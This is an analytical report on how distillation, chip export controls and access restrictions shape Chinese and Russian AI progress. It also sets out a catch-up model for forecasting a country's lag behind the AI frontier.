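In its strict form, distillation requires access to the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher model gives "Paris" a 90% chance of being the next word and "Lyon" 5%, the student model learns to match the whole list, by minimising this quantity:

loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

Customers of a closed model usually see only the words it chose, not the probabilities it gave to other words. A developer can still collect difficult questions, buy the closed model's answers, discard the bad ones and train its own model to produce the rest. Its model learns less from each word than it would with the probabilities, but the developer needs only a customer account to get the answers.

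Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found examples of Chinese developers training models on the output of American ones (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In November 2024, two months after OpenAI previewed o1, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers. They had another OpenAI model translate the answers and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's models. Alibaba's researchers described a more systematic version of this method in April 2025. Chinese companies have since written software to automate the process, and they employ specialists to prepare the material.

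Distillation needs little data. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens, or short pieces of text, were enough to distil R1 into other models. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

However, small students perform much worse than their teacher on hard problems. The teacher, R1, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and scored 79.8% on a hard mathematics competition. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. On an easier set of problems, the smallest student scored 83.9% and R1 scored 97.3%. A distilled model can therefore score close to its teacher on one test and far below it on another. It also can't learn from answers its teacher can't give, so copying alone is unlikely to take a country past the frontier.

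A deeper disagreement is over how much distillation matters for reasoning. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) argues from experience at the AI company Zyphra that the largest gains come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model tries a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A teacher model's answers are of little use at this stage because the model has to learn from its own attempts.

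Borrowed answers help the model get started. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it needs 10,000 attempts on average to get one success to learn from. If training on a teacher model's solutions raises its chance to one in ten, it needs only ten. But Beren says that getting started is rarely the main difficulty, and notes that DeepSeek successfully trained one version of R1 without any borrowed reasoning, though less efficiently. Chinese experts could also write example solutions themselves, but that would be slower and more expensive.

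On this view, distillation mainly saves compute and money, which matters most to a company short of both. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs severalfold, but not tenfold.

A threefold saving in compute from distillation would equal roughly six months of progress if the frontier's effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips, grows tenfold each year (log 3 ÷ log 10 ≈ 0.48 years). A company that lost access to distillation would fall back by that much once, then continue at its old pace. The true figure is probably lower if Beren is right, because the saving would apply to only part of the training.

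### How much Chinese progress depends on American models

US officials think Chinese AI developers depend heavily on American models. In September 2026 the FBI and two other federal agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of buying bulk subscriptions to American models and training on the outputs. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports the accusation and the Chinese foreign ministry's reply that it was "groundless". In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

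There is good evidence that large-scale distillation happened. Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). If each contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 23 billion tokens, several times the number needed to distil R1. But the number of exchanges doesn't show how much Moonshot's models gained from them. One US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor among several.

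The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats Kimi K3's weak results in cyberattacks as support for the distillation accusations, since distilled models tend to be uneven. This is weak evidence, because a company that had concentrated on web-page coding would produce the same pattern, and Moonshot improved its cyber results considerably within three months.

Efficiency is another explanation. A standard language model compares each token with all the others, so 100,000 tokens require about 10 billion comparisons. If the model first selects the 10,000 most relevant tokens and compares each token only with those, it needs about 1 billion. Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese laboratories had found methods that reduce this work about tenfold because they had too little compute to waste.

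Lower prices for users are less convincing evidence of efficiency, because prices also reflect profit margins and subsidies. Prices have also changed quickly. In September a company that tracks business use of AI said Chinese models could handle about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the American cost. By December, Huxiu reported that Z.AI's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task on the Artificial Analysis tests, while a higher-scoring OpenAI model cost $1.01.

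A follower can save compute through distillation and efficiency at the same time. The evidence suggests that distillation has helped Chinese developers substantially, but not that they would have stalled without it. The outputs of American models can't account for the methods that DeepSeek invented and published, or for the reinforcement learning that each company had to do itself.

tilmanr and Schaeffer separate China's home-grown capabilities, which come from its own compute, talent and data, from those that derive from the United States. The distinction matters most for forecasts in which American progress changes. If American companies slowed down, a Chinese company seven months behind could continue at its usual speed and catch up if it relied on its own research. If it relied on distillation, it would soon run out of better answers to copy.

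### The restrictions of November 2026

Both channels narrowed in late 2026. On 19 November, a US rule on the remote use of American chips took effect. Chinese companies had been avoiding the ban on importing these chips by renting them in other countries. A supplier now needs a licence if a foreign data centre provides companies from China and other embargoed countries with more than the compute of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*).

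That limit is low enough to slow the training of large models. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and training might use 40% of that. On 750 H100s, training R1 would take about five months, given Epoch AI's estimate that it required 4 × 10^24 operations. Training GPT-5 would take about seven years, though the estimate of its training compute is much more speculative. A company could try to train one model across several smaller sites, but that is harder.

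At the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distil. The first reports of the effects come from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but then aimed for the end of the year. One person said the safeguards against distillation were partly to blame for the delay. The chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

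Moonshot releases a major model about every six months. It expects that interval to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, which would put the release of Kimi K4 in mid-2027. It has looked for more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to Constantin.

These reports rely on a few people whose motives are unknown, and a company that is behind schedule has reasons to blame Washington. The gap in the December rankings grew mainly because American companies released better models, and the restrictions are too recent to have caused much of it.

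### Lost chips and lost information

Moonshot's problems in July 2026 clearly came from a lack of chips. Days after Kimi K3 came out, the company stopped accepting new subscribers because it didn't have enough compute to serve them (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). It had already built the model, so more foreign knowledge would have helped little.

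The possible doubling of Moonshot's release interval is also an estimate of the effect of losing chips, so it would be a mistake for a forecast to treat it as an effect of information isolation. If each major model is four months behind the frontier at release and a new one comes out every six months, the lag grows to ten months before the next release and averages seven. With a release every twelve months, it grows to sixteen months and averages ten. This assumes that each new model still gets back to within four months of the frontier. If each one improved only as much as before, Moonshot would advance at half its former speed and fall another six months behind every year. China as a whole would lose less ground, because other companies would release models in between.

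The only reported delay attributed to lost information is that of GLM-5.5, which slipped about a month, from November to the end of the year. Distillation safeguards explain only part of that delay. The chip rule could add a few weeks to three months, or more. If these reports are accurate, losing chips has so far threatened Chinese developers more than losing answers from American models.

But the block on distillation is only partial. When OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became harder to copy, Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's. In Esposito's simulation, too, a partial closure did far less harm than a complete one. We can therefore infer little from the figure of a month or less for GLM-5.5 about what would happen if every strong American model became impossible to distil.

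Losing distillation and losing chips also make each other worse. Distillation saves compute, so losing it hurts more when chips are scarce, while a company with plenty of chips can replace another model's answers with its own trial and error. This makes it difficult to tell how much of a delay each loss caused, as with the causes of the Soviet lag.

The next models from Z.AI and Moonshot may help show whether the restrictions on chips or on distillation matter more, because the two affect the companies differently. Z.AI has started using its own data centre with Chinese chips, so it depends less on foreign compute. Moonshot rents compute abroad but has found other models to distil. If Moonshot falls behind and Z.AI recovers, chips are the more likely cause. If both keep to their revised schedules but their models are weaker on the skills they used to distil, losing access to the original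 models' answers probably mattered more.

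## Russia's restrictions and its dependence on Chinese models

Russia has little legal access to American AI chips and services, but its companies can download the best Chinese models. They run these models on their own servers, sell access to them and build most Russian models on them. The AI they use can therefore be about as close to the frontier as China's open-weight models are. The models that Russian companies develop themselves are probably a year to a year and a half behind American ones, mainly because Russia lacks compute.

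### What Russia blocks and what others deny it

Both Russia and foreign organisations have added restrictions since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. These are some of the main ones:

| Date | Restriction | Imposed by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2022 | MIT ends its partnership with Skoltech, a technical university in Moscow | foreign university |
| March 2022 | Russia blocks Facebook, Instagram and Twitter | Russia |
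| 2022 | The United States stops sales of advanced AI chips to Russia | foreign government |
| November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT without offering it in Russia | foreign company |
| March 2024 | Russia bans publicity for VPNs and other ways round its blocks | Russia |
| Summer 2024 | YouTube becomes very slow on Russian networks | Russia |
| November 2024 | CERN, the European physics laboratory, ends its cooperation with Russia | foreign laboratory |
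| From May 2025 | Regional shutdowns of mobile internet become frequent, with officials citing drone attacks | Russia |
| Autumn 2026 | Anthropic blocks more Russian accounts | foreign company |

Russia is spending heavily on internet controls. The internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, has spent 2.27 billion roubles on filtering traffic with machine learning, according to The Moscow Times' *Роскомнадзор потратил 2 миллиарда рублей на ИИ для блокировок VPN* (2026). The plan for 2026 adds almost 10.2 billion roubles for filtering equipment. In October, CNews' *Нейросети нацелят против россиян. Их обучат выявлять и блокировать VPN* (2026) reported that officials had considered using AI to detect VPNs and hoped to make the blocking 95% effective. Experts who spoke about Roskomnadzor's system expect it to disrupt company VPNs and cloud services by mistake.

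So far, these controls have probably affected AI developers less than the foreign restrictions have. Most important AI papers are free online, and mobile internet shutdowns barely affect laboratories with fixed connections. Sber, Russia's largest bank and the developer of GigaChat, publishes models on Hugging Face, the American site that is the main place to share open-weight models, so its engineers can evidently still use it. The blocks may still take up engineers' time, as the loss of Google did in China, but there seems to be no similar estimate for Russia.

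Foreign restrictions reduce Russian researchers' personal contact with colleagues abroad and make American models hard to use or distil. The chip embargo limits Russia's access to compute rather than to information.

### The AI law of 2026

Russia's first comprehensive AI law took effect on 1 September 2026, after the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed it on 8 July and President Vladimir Putin signed it on 26 July. It covers general-purpose models with at least 1 billion parameters. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) calls this threshold crude because it includes small models that run on local hardware as well as far larger ones.

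The law creates two special categories, "sovereign" and "national" models, under rules that start on 1 March 2027. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the conditions for both:

- **Ownership.** The Russian state, a regional or local government, or a Russian citizen without foreign citizenship must hold more than 50% of the votes in the company.
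- **Data.** The company must process requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres inside Russia.
- **Values.** The model must comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

A sovereign model must also be Russian at every stage, and its developer must be able to repeat the whole process, including training. A national model can use foreign components with an open-source licence, as long as a Russian company controls its essential characteristics. By these definitions, a model that starts from Qwen's parameters could qualify as national but not as sovereign, because its Russian developer can't repeat Alibaba's training.

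The values test doesn't exist yet. Kuteynikov and Popovets describe a proposal that the digital ministry is drafting with the security service and the export-control agency. Developers would disclose a model's architecture and filters. Accredited laboratories would then question the model and try to bypass its safeguards, and the ministry would make the final decision. A presidential official said in October that the rules were still in preparation, according to Российская газета's *Разрабатываются подзаконные акты о духовных ценностях в искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

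The final law contains no general ban on foreign models. Businesses can choose their own technology, according to *В России отказались от запрета зарубежных нейросетей* (Кодачигов, 2026), which was based on the final text. But the government can require sovereign or national models in state information systems and other sensitive sectors. Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) adds that existing systems are exempt until September 2032 if their data stay in Russia.

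A strict ban would have been hard to comply with. *Inside Russia's "Sovereign AI" Plan*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that even Rosneft, Russia's largest oil company, doubted that the sovereign and national models in an earlier draft of the law were feasible. The law as passed adds little to most companies' information isolation. Its effect on state bodies could be larger, depending on how many sectors the government reserves for Russian models and how much weaker those models are.

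### How Russian companies build their models

A developer that trains a language model from scratch begins with random parameters and adjusts them over a huge amount of text. It can save most of this work by starting with the parameters of an open-weight model, then training further on Russian text and on the tasks its customers need. Most Russian developers do this:

| Model | Developer | Starting point |
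| --- | --- | --- |
| GigaChat | Sber | random parameters, with an architecture modelled on DeepSeek's |
| YandexGPT 5 Pro | Yandex, the search company | Qwen-2.5-32B |
| Alice AI LLM | Yandex | Qwen3-235B |
| T-Pro 2.0 | T-Bank | Qwen3-32B |
| Cotype | MTS, a mobile operator | Qwen-2.5-32B |
| BerryLM | Wildberries, an online retailer | a Qwen model |

Most of these details come from company documents and an investigation by the newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe, summarised in bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). Kuteynikov and Popovets add that T-Bank and MTS have moved from one generation of Qwen to the next, so their newest models may use later versions.

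Yandex said it does this because a full training cycle for Alice AI LLM took "an order of magnitude less time" starting from Qwen's parameters than from random ones. If the frontier's effective compute grows tenfold each year, a tenfold saving is equivalent to about a year of progress. That is more than the roughly six months estimated for distillation, but it relies on Yandex's own comparison with a training run that it apparently never did.

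Sber trains GigaChat itself, but its engineers describe the design as modelled on DeepSeek's. One version of GigaChat 3 is close in size to DeepSeek-R1. It has 702 billion parameters and uses 36 billion at a time, compared with 671 billion and 37 billion for DeepSeek-R1. Sber's paper *GigaChat Family* (2025) lists in-house teams for preparing data, training models and dividing text into tokens, which fits the company's claim to have trained its own parameters. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that an earlier model, GigaChat MAX, was based on DeepSeek's code. Sber could have used that code and still trained its own parameters, because code and architecture determine how a model works but don't contain what it has learned.

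Sber's later models follow a similar pattern. According to VerKo (2026), *Доступна в «ГигаЧате»: Сбер представил флагманскую ИИ-модель GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, the July 2026 model has Sber's own architecture with linear attention. Linear attention keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing every token with all the others, so doubling the text roughly doubles the work instead of quadrupling it. Kuteynikov and Popovets call the attention in Sber's latest version "Qwen-style", so "own architecture" probably means that Sber combined and adapted published designs.

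GigaChat 4 followed on 26 November. Sber says it can take in up to a million tokens at once and carry out more than a hundred steps in one task (Петрова, 2026, *Сбер изменил архитектуру языковой модели GigaChat*). Three days earlier, the business newspaper Vedomosti had reported that experts estimated Sber's coming model, the largest in Russia, would cost 4 to 6 billion roubles (Ведомости, 2026, *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября*). That is roughly $50 million to $70 million, or about half of what the state planned to spend on internet filtering equipment in 2026.

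Using open weights is much easier than copying IBM's System/360 was for the Soviets, because a downloaded model already runs on any suitable chips. But developers don't learn how to train such a model by downloading it. Sber's approach costs more, but its engineers get practice training a large model, which would be valuable if China stopped publishing its best ones.

### How far behind Russian models are

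Independent test results are scarce. Kuteynikov and Popovets found no Russian models on international leaderboards, and found them well outside the top ten on two Russian-language ones, MERA and LLM Arena. Novaya Gazeta Europe reported that GigaChat failed rather basic tasks, but a few failures aren't enough to estimate how many months Russian models lag behind.

The Russian-language results are more worrying because local developers used to have a clear advantage in the language. In January 2025, The Moscow Times cited a Sber technical blog that called Qwen nearly unusable in Russian. By the first half of 2026, Qwen was the most popular foreign model on Yandex's cloud platform.

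Most published estimates of the lag come from Sber. Alexander Vedyakhin, its first deputy chief executive, told Bryanski and Fabrichnaya (2025) in June 2025 that Russia was six to nine months behind the United States and China. The Kathmandu Post (2025) carried the same estimate that November. He also said that month that the new GigaChat Ultra Preview was on par with "ChatGPT 5.0". OpenAI had released GPT-5 three months earlier, so this comparison implied a shorter lag than his own estimate.

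In September 2026, Sber's chief executive, German Gref, said that Russian models were about half a year behind Chinese ones, and that China was about as far behind the United States (Компьютерра's *Российским ИИ-моделям не хватает вычислительных мощностей для конкуренции с Китаем* (2026)). Together these imply a lag of about a year behind the American frontier. With a Chinese lag of five to eight months, Gref's figure for Russia gives 11 to 14 months:

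Russian lag ≈ Chinese lag + lag behind China ≈ (5 to 8) + 6 = 11 to 14 months

A separate estimate based on YandexGPT 5 Pro gives a similar result. Yandex released the model in February 2025, about five months after Alibaba released Qwen2.5. If Qwen2.5 was about seven months behind the frontier at release, as Chinese models have been on average, the Yandex model would have been about twelve months behind when it came out. The true lag was probably longer, because Yandex started from a 32-billion-parameter model that was not Alibaba's strongest. Yandex's extra training may have made up some of the difference, especially in Russian.

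Sber has an interest in appearing competitive, and the leaderboards suggest its models are further behind than it estimates. A lag of 12 to 18 months seems reasonable for the best Russian-developed models in late 2026, but the 18-month figure is a judgment. A score for GigaChat 4 on the ECI or another broad international index would be much better evidence than any of these comparisons.

### Chinese models on Russian clouds

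Russian companies can rent Chinese models from Russian cloud providers instead of waiting for Russian models to improve. The providers run the downloaded parameters in their own data centres, so customers' data stay in Russia and no foreign company can close their accounts.

Use grew very quickly in 2026. Customers of Yandex AI Studio used 597 billion tokens in the first half of the year, 18 times as many as a year earlier, according to 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *媒体：俄罗斯企业加大对中国大语言模型的使用* (2026), from the Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) gives the shares:

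| Models | Share of tokens on Yandex AI Studio |
| --- | --- |
| Yandex's own | 54% |
| Qwen | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek | 13.5% |
| GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight models | 7.5% |

Qwen and DeepSeek together made up about 35% of the tokens, but this understates the dependence on China because some of Yandex's own models started from Qwen. If all of them did, almost 89% of the tokens would come from Chinese models or models built on them. That is an upper limit, since Yandex may have trained some of its smaller models from scratch. There is also an American share, because Russians can use OpenAI's open-weight models even though OpenAI doesn't serve them as customers.

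MTS's cloud company reported 400 billion tokens from Chinese models over the same six months, 11 times as many as in all of 2025. The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026) lists 261.1 billion for Qwen, 91.2 billion for GLM and 81.4 billion for Kimi. These add up to about 434 billion, so the figures may cover slightly different periods, but the discrepancy is small compared with the growth.

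### The grey market for American models

Some Russian customers still want American models, and an industry has grown to supply them. Legal resellers buy access through companies they set up abroad and sell it to clients in Russia. Unofficial sellers run many accounts, resell the same subscription repeatedly or buy access through Chinese intermediaries.

There were almost no unofficial sellers of AI access at the end of 2025, but about 50 by August 2026. The reseller GPTunneL estimated their turnover at 100 to 150 million roubles a month, compared with 700 million for legal suppliers, according to The Moscow Times' *Россияне начали тратить сотни миллионов на «подпольный» доступ к ИИ после блокировок* (2026). That puts the grey market at 13% to 18% of total sales. GPTunneL expected its turnover to double by the end of the year. These figures are rough, because GPTunneL competes with the unofficial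 sellers and a grey market is hard to audit.

Anthropic's blocks increased demand in the autumn, but they can't explain the growth before August. Low prices are a better explanation. Unofficial access can cost 70% less than the developer's official rate, and a source at a cloud provider told Vedomosti that Chinese intermediaries often charge only 10% of the real price. They can charge so little because they keep the customers' questions and the models' answers as training material.

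If this is right, Russian customers are helping to pay for the distillation of American models in China. Some of the American models' capabilities may then reach Russia through the next open-weight Chinese release. The customers also send company data to an unknown intermediary, which limits what a bank or government office can safely do with the service.

The grey market makes the foreign ban on AI services fairly weak for ordinary users. The grey market is less useful to developers who want to train on a model's answers, because they need a large and steady supply. In October, Anthropic asked blocked users for a passport and didn't accept Russian ones. A blocked individual can buy another account, but repeated interruptions would be more serious for a laboratory that needs billions of tokens.

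### Chips and money

Russia has a severe shortage of compute. Nvidia's advanced chips have been under embargo since 2022, and bne IntelliNews reports that grey-market imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026. One reason may be that Nvidia can now estimate a chip's location from network delays and disable chips in Russia. Russia's own AI accelerators, from Baikal, are not due until about 2029 or 2030.

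China is only a partial substitute. In May 2026 Gref said that Sber hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips, but Reuters noted that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were also rushing to order Huawei's newest ones. The state-controlled bank VTB began installing Chinese processors in March 2026 and says they work reliably, according to T-invariant's *“Sovereign” AI on Chinese Chips*. But a bank needs far fewer chips to run existing models than a frontier developer needs to train new ones.

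The difference in money is even larger. Four American companies, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, planned to invest $635 billion to $665 billion in 2026, while all Russian companies together had $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion for AI hardware. The American total is about 250 to 440 times larger, but it includes spending on things other than AI, so the true ratio is somewhat smaller. Electricity is also a limit, because utilities in the Moscow region are refusing to connect new data centres.

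Gref argues that compute matters mainly because it determines how many experiments a developer can run in parallel. If two laboratories each have 100 ideas to test and each test takes a week, a laboratory that can run 50 tests at once finishes in two weeks, while one that can run five needs 20. The first finds out which ideas work 18 weeks sooner, even if both have read the same papers.

### People

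Russia also lost many specialists. In December 2022 the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists, or roughly 10% of employees at IT companies, had left during the year and not returned. He said 80% of them were still working for Russian companies from abroad. In early 2024 Novaya Gazeta Europe counted at least 2,500 scientists who had left since the invasion.

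Neither figure directly measures the loss to Russian AI, because most IT specialists don't train language models. A few dozen experienced people could matter more than thousands of others. Emigrants who kept their Russian jobs may have improved their employers' access to foreign knowledge. But those who joined foreign laboratories took with them the experience that Russian developers would need to train a strong model from scratch.

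### How much of the lag comes from lost information

A comparison with China suggests that lost access to information explains little of the difference between Russian and Chinese models. Developers in both countries can read the same papers and download the same open-weight models, and both lack normal access to the leading American services. China has far more chips, engineers and investment, which more likely explain its lead. It also has several strong companies that learn from one another's staff, and Russia may lack the know-how that spreads this way.

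Gref blames Russia's lag almost entirely on a lack of compute and says that Russian work is as good in other respects. He runs a bank that needs chips, so he has an obvious reason to say this, but Russian developers' choices support his argument. Yandex, T-Bank and MTS use Qwen's parameters even though DeepSeek has published much of its method, which suggests that the cost of training is a bigger obstacle than not knowing how to do it.

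Full access to American AI services would probably shorten Russia's lag by a few months at most. Russian developers could distil the best American models directly, but they already get some of the same benefit from the parameters of Chinese models, which contain some knowledge from American ones. More chips would help more, but only if Russia also had the people to use them. Part of the remaining lag is passed on from China, because a Russian model built on Qwen inherits whatever delay chip controls and secrecy have already caused Alibaba.

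### What happens if China closes its models

In July 2026 there were reports that China might restrict foreigners' access to its future models. Стаценко, in *Китай может ограничить иностранцам доступ к передовым ИИ-моделям*, asked Russian technology companies about the risk and found little panic. Large companies expected to switch quickly to other models. Start-ups and companies without their own AI infrastructure would have more trouble.

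China couldn't take back models that Russians had already downloaded, so the effect would build up slowly. Suppose the best available Chinese model is seven months behind the frontier when China stops publishing. If Russia finds no replacement and makes no progress of its own, it will be 19 months behind after a year. If Russian developers can improve the old model at half the frontier's speed, it will be about 13 months behind. American open-weight models would limit the damage further, as long as OpenAI or others kept releasing good ones.

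The companies' calm therefore seems justified for the first few months but not for several years. Their alternatives are weaker than the Chinese models, or the companies would already be using those alternatives more. Developers would also be harmed more than calculated, because Yandex, T-Bank and MTS would lose the starting point for their next models and need far more compute to replace it.

China has reasons to keep giving Russia access to its models. The Valdai Club, a Russian foreign-policy forum, argues that Russian developers could help Chinese AI products enter other post-Soviet markets (俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *报告：俄罗斯企业对中国人工智能模型的兴趣日益增长* (2026)). It also thinks that China's experience of running AI on mixed types of chips could help Russia get more from its scarce hardware. But Russia is a small market for Alibaba or Moonshot, and it has little to offer that would dissuade Beijing from keeping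 the best models at home.

For now, access to Chinese AI has spared Russia most of the harm of losing access to American AI. Russia can use nearly everything China publishes, which keeps it roughly as close to the frontier as China is. It can't expect to overtake China this way, and a successful American effort to slow Chinese developers would slow Russia too, even if that weren't the intent.

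## How to put isolation into a national AI forecast

Forecasters can estimate the effect of isolation with a simple model of how followers catch up. In this model, a country that loses some of its channels for knowledge ends up further behind the leader, but the gap eventually stops growing. If it loses all of them, it falls further behind every month. The model covers only knowledge, so forecasters have to add the effect of compute separately.

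### The catch-up model

Nelson and Phelps (1966) tried to explain how education speeds up the adoption of new technology in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. They noted that better-educated American farmers adopted new methods earlier, probably because they could judge which ones were promising. In their model, a follower makes more progress the further behind it is, because it has more to copy, and education speeds up the copying.

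Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, use a version in which the follower also makes discoveries of its own. In simplified form:

frontier's progress per year = g × T

follower's progress per year = φ × (T − A) + r × A

T is the frontier's knowledge and A is the follower's. T grows at rate g, φ is the speed of diffusion, and r is the rate at which A would grow from domestic research alone.

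A follower close to the frontier has little to copy, so it drops back. One that is far behind has a lot to copy, so it gains ground. If r is below g and φ is above zero, the follower ends up at the distance where it grows exactly as fast as the frontier. Dividing the follower's progress by A and setting the result equal to g gives:

g = φ × (T/A − 1) + r, so T/A = 1 + (g − r)/φ

The frontier was at the follower's present level one lag ago and has since grown by a factor of e^(g × lag). Therefore:

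lag = (1/g) × ln(1 + (g − r)/φ)

Suppose that frontier knowledge triples every year, which makes g about 1.1. Some illustrative values for the other two numbers give these lags:

| Diffusion speed (φ) | Home research (r) | Steady lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 4.8 months |
| 1 | 0 | 8.1 months |
| 1 | 0.55 | 4.8 months |
| 0 | 0.55 | none: the lag grows by half a month each month |

Domestic research at half the frontier's pace makes up for diffusion at half the speed. But without any diffusion, the same research matches only half of the frontier's progress, so the lag keeps growing.

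### Partial and total isolation

A forecaster can't infer from a measured lag how much a country depends on foreign knowledge. A lag of 4.8 months could come from fast diffusion and no domestic research, or from slower diffusion and a lot of domestic research.

For partial isolation this matters less than it seems to. The steady lag depends on (g − r)/φ, and halving φ doubles that term whatever r is. Both of the countries with a lag of 4.8 months would therefore end up 8.1 months behind. If a share *s* of the country's diffusion survives, the new lag is:

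new lag = (1/g) × ln(1 + (e^(g × old lag) − 1)/s)

A country that starts six months behind in knowledge would settle at 7.4 months behind if it kept three quarters of its diffusion, 9.8 months if it kept half, and 14.9 months if it kept a quarter. The harm rises steeply as the last channels close, as it did in Esposito's simulation of a closed American border.

The lag also takes time to reach its new level. If φ falls from 2 to 1 and there is no home research, the lag starts at 4.8 months, rises to 6.8 months after half a year and 7.6 after a year, and eventually approaches 8.1. A forecast for next year therefore shouldn't include the whole effect.

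Under total isolation, however, all progress depends on home research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives one estimate of how much of a follower's AI progress comes from its own work. Gan's follower is six months behind but would need twelve months to catch a leader that stopped completely, because there is less to copy as the gap closes. From these two figures, Gan calculates that 81% of the follower's progress initially comes from diffusion. If the same split held in the model above, r would be about 0.2, and a follower that lost every channel would fall about 0.8 months further behind each month.

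Gan's 81% depends on figures from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, which had judged them plausible but had not measured them. In a simpler version of Gan's calculation, shortening the lag from six months to four raises diffusion's share from 80% to 94%, and lengthening it to eight months lowers the share to 58%.

One recent test doesn't fit the catch-up model well. If followers copy leaders, a stronger leader should help them improve faster. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compared AI developers' new models with their previous ones, skill by skill, and found that developers improved most where they lagged. But after accounting for a developer's own starting level, it found no evidence that a stronger rival predicted a stronger new model. Some catching up may happen because weak skills are easier to improve, and that kind of catching up would continue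 in isolation. This is a reason to put less weight on diffusion, although the study would miss advances that spread to every developer within the same quarter.

### When the frontier speeds up

Faster progress at the frontier can shorten a follower's lag in time while widening its gap in capability. With φ = 1 and no home research, doubling g from 1.1 to 2.2 shortens the steady lag from 8.1 months to 6.3. But the frontier's knowledge rises from 2.1 times the follower's to 3.2 times, because the frontier advances more in each month of lag.

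When g doubles, the lag can grow or shrink, depending on home research. If home research stays at 0.55, the lag rises slightly, from 4.8 months to 5.3, because the follower's own work covers a smaller part of the frontier's progress. If home research also doubles, the lag falls to about 4 months. The capability gap widens in every case, so a forecast should give both the lag and the gap.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer. If so, a lag that stays constant in months may already be hiding a growing gap in capability.

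### What the model leaves out

Compute, money and talent don't appear in the equations, though all three affect how much research a country can do and how quickly it can use foreign ideas. In Gan's model, where research depends on compute, a follower with as much compute as the leader needs 4.4 months instead of 12 to catch a leader that has stopped. Both followers start six months behind.

The model also overstates how well weak countries do, because it assumes that a follower can always use what it sees. Benhabib and Spiegel therefore test a version in which diffusion weakens as the distance to the frontier grows. In that version, a follower keeps up only if φ + r is greater than g. A country with φ = 1 and no home research, which settles 8.1 months behind in the original model, would keep falling further behind.

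Data on productivity in 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 fit this harsher version better. That version implied that 27 countries had too little schooling in 1960 to grow as fast as the United States, and 22 of them did fall further behind. Whole economies are only loosely comparable to AI laboratories, but Soviet factories also got little from foreign know-how that they weren't equipped to use.

The forecasting model also leaves out sudden breakthroughs, because its frontier advances smoothly. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes how developers turned from training ever larger models to building reasoning models. A change like this can make a leader's accumulated advantage less useful, or suddenly give the leader a new one. Caputo expected that many more companies would be able to build frontier models if scale stopped being the main route to progress. A forecaster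 can widen the forecast's range to allow for such changes, but can't work out from the equations how much to widen it.

### From the model to a forecast

The model can be turned into five steps:

1. List the channels the country uses and divide φ among them. The shares will be guesses, but writing them down makes it clear which guesses affect the result.
2. Judge which channels are closed, and for whom. A firewall that stops most engineers may not stop the best laboratory. Channels that are open today may also close without warning.
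3. Look for substitutes, especially a second supplier. China plays this role for Russia. Check whether the second supplier depends on the first, because it may then pass on a delay of its own.
4. Estimate home research as the pace the country could keep up alone, with the people and chips it actually has.
5. Add compute, and compare the best laboratories instead of whole countries.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives an example of how quickly a channel can close. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew both models worldwide. Even companies and officials in allied countries got no warning. A forecast should therefore include some chance that even a friendly country will lose foreign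 AI services.

For the last step, suppose again that the frontier's effective compute grows tenfold a year. Then:

capability lag in years = log₁₀(T/A × leader's compute ÷ follower's compute)

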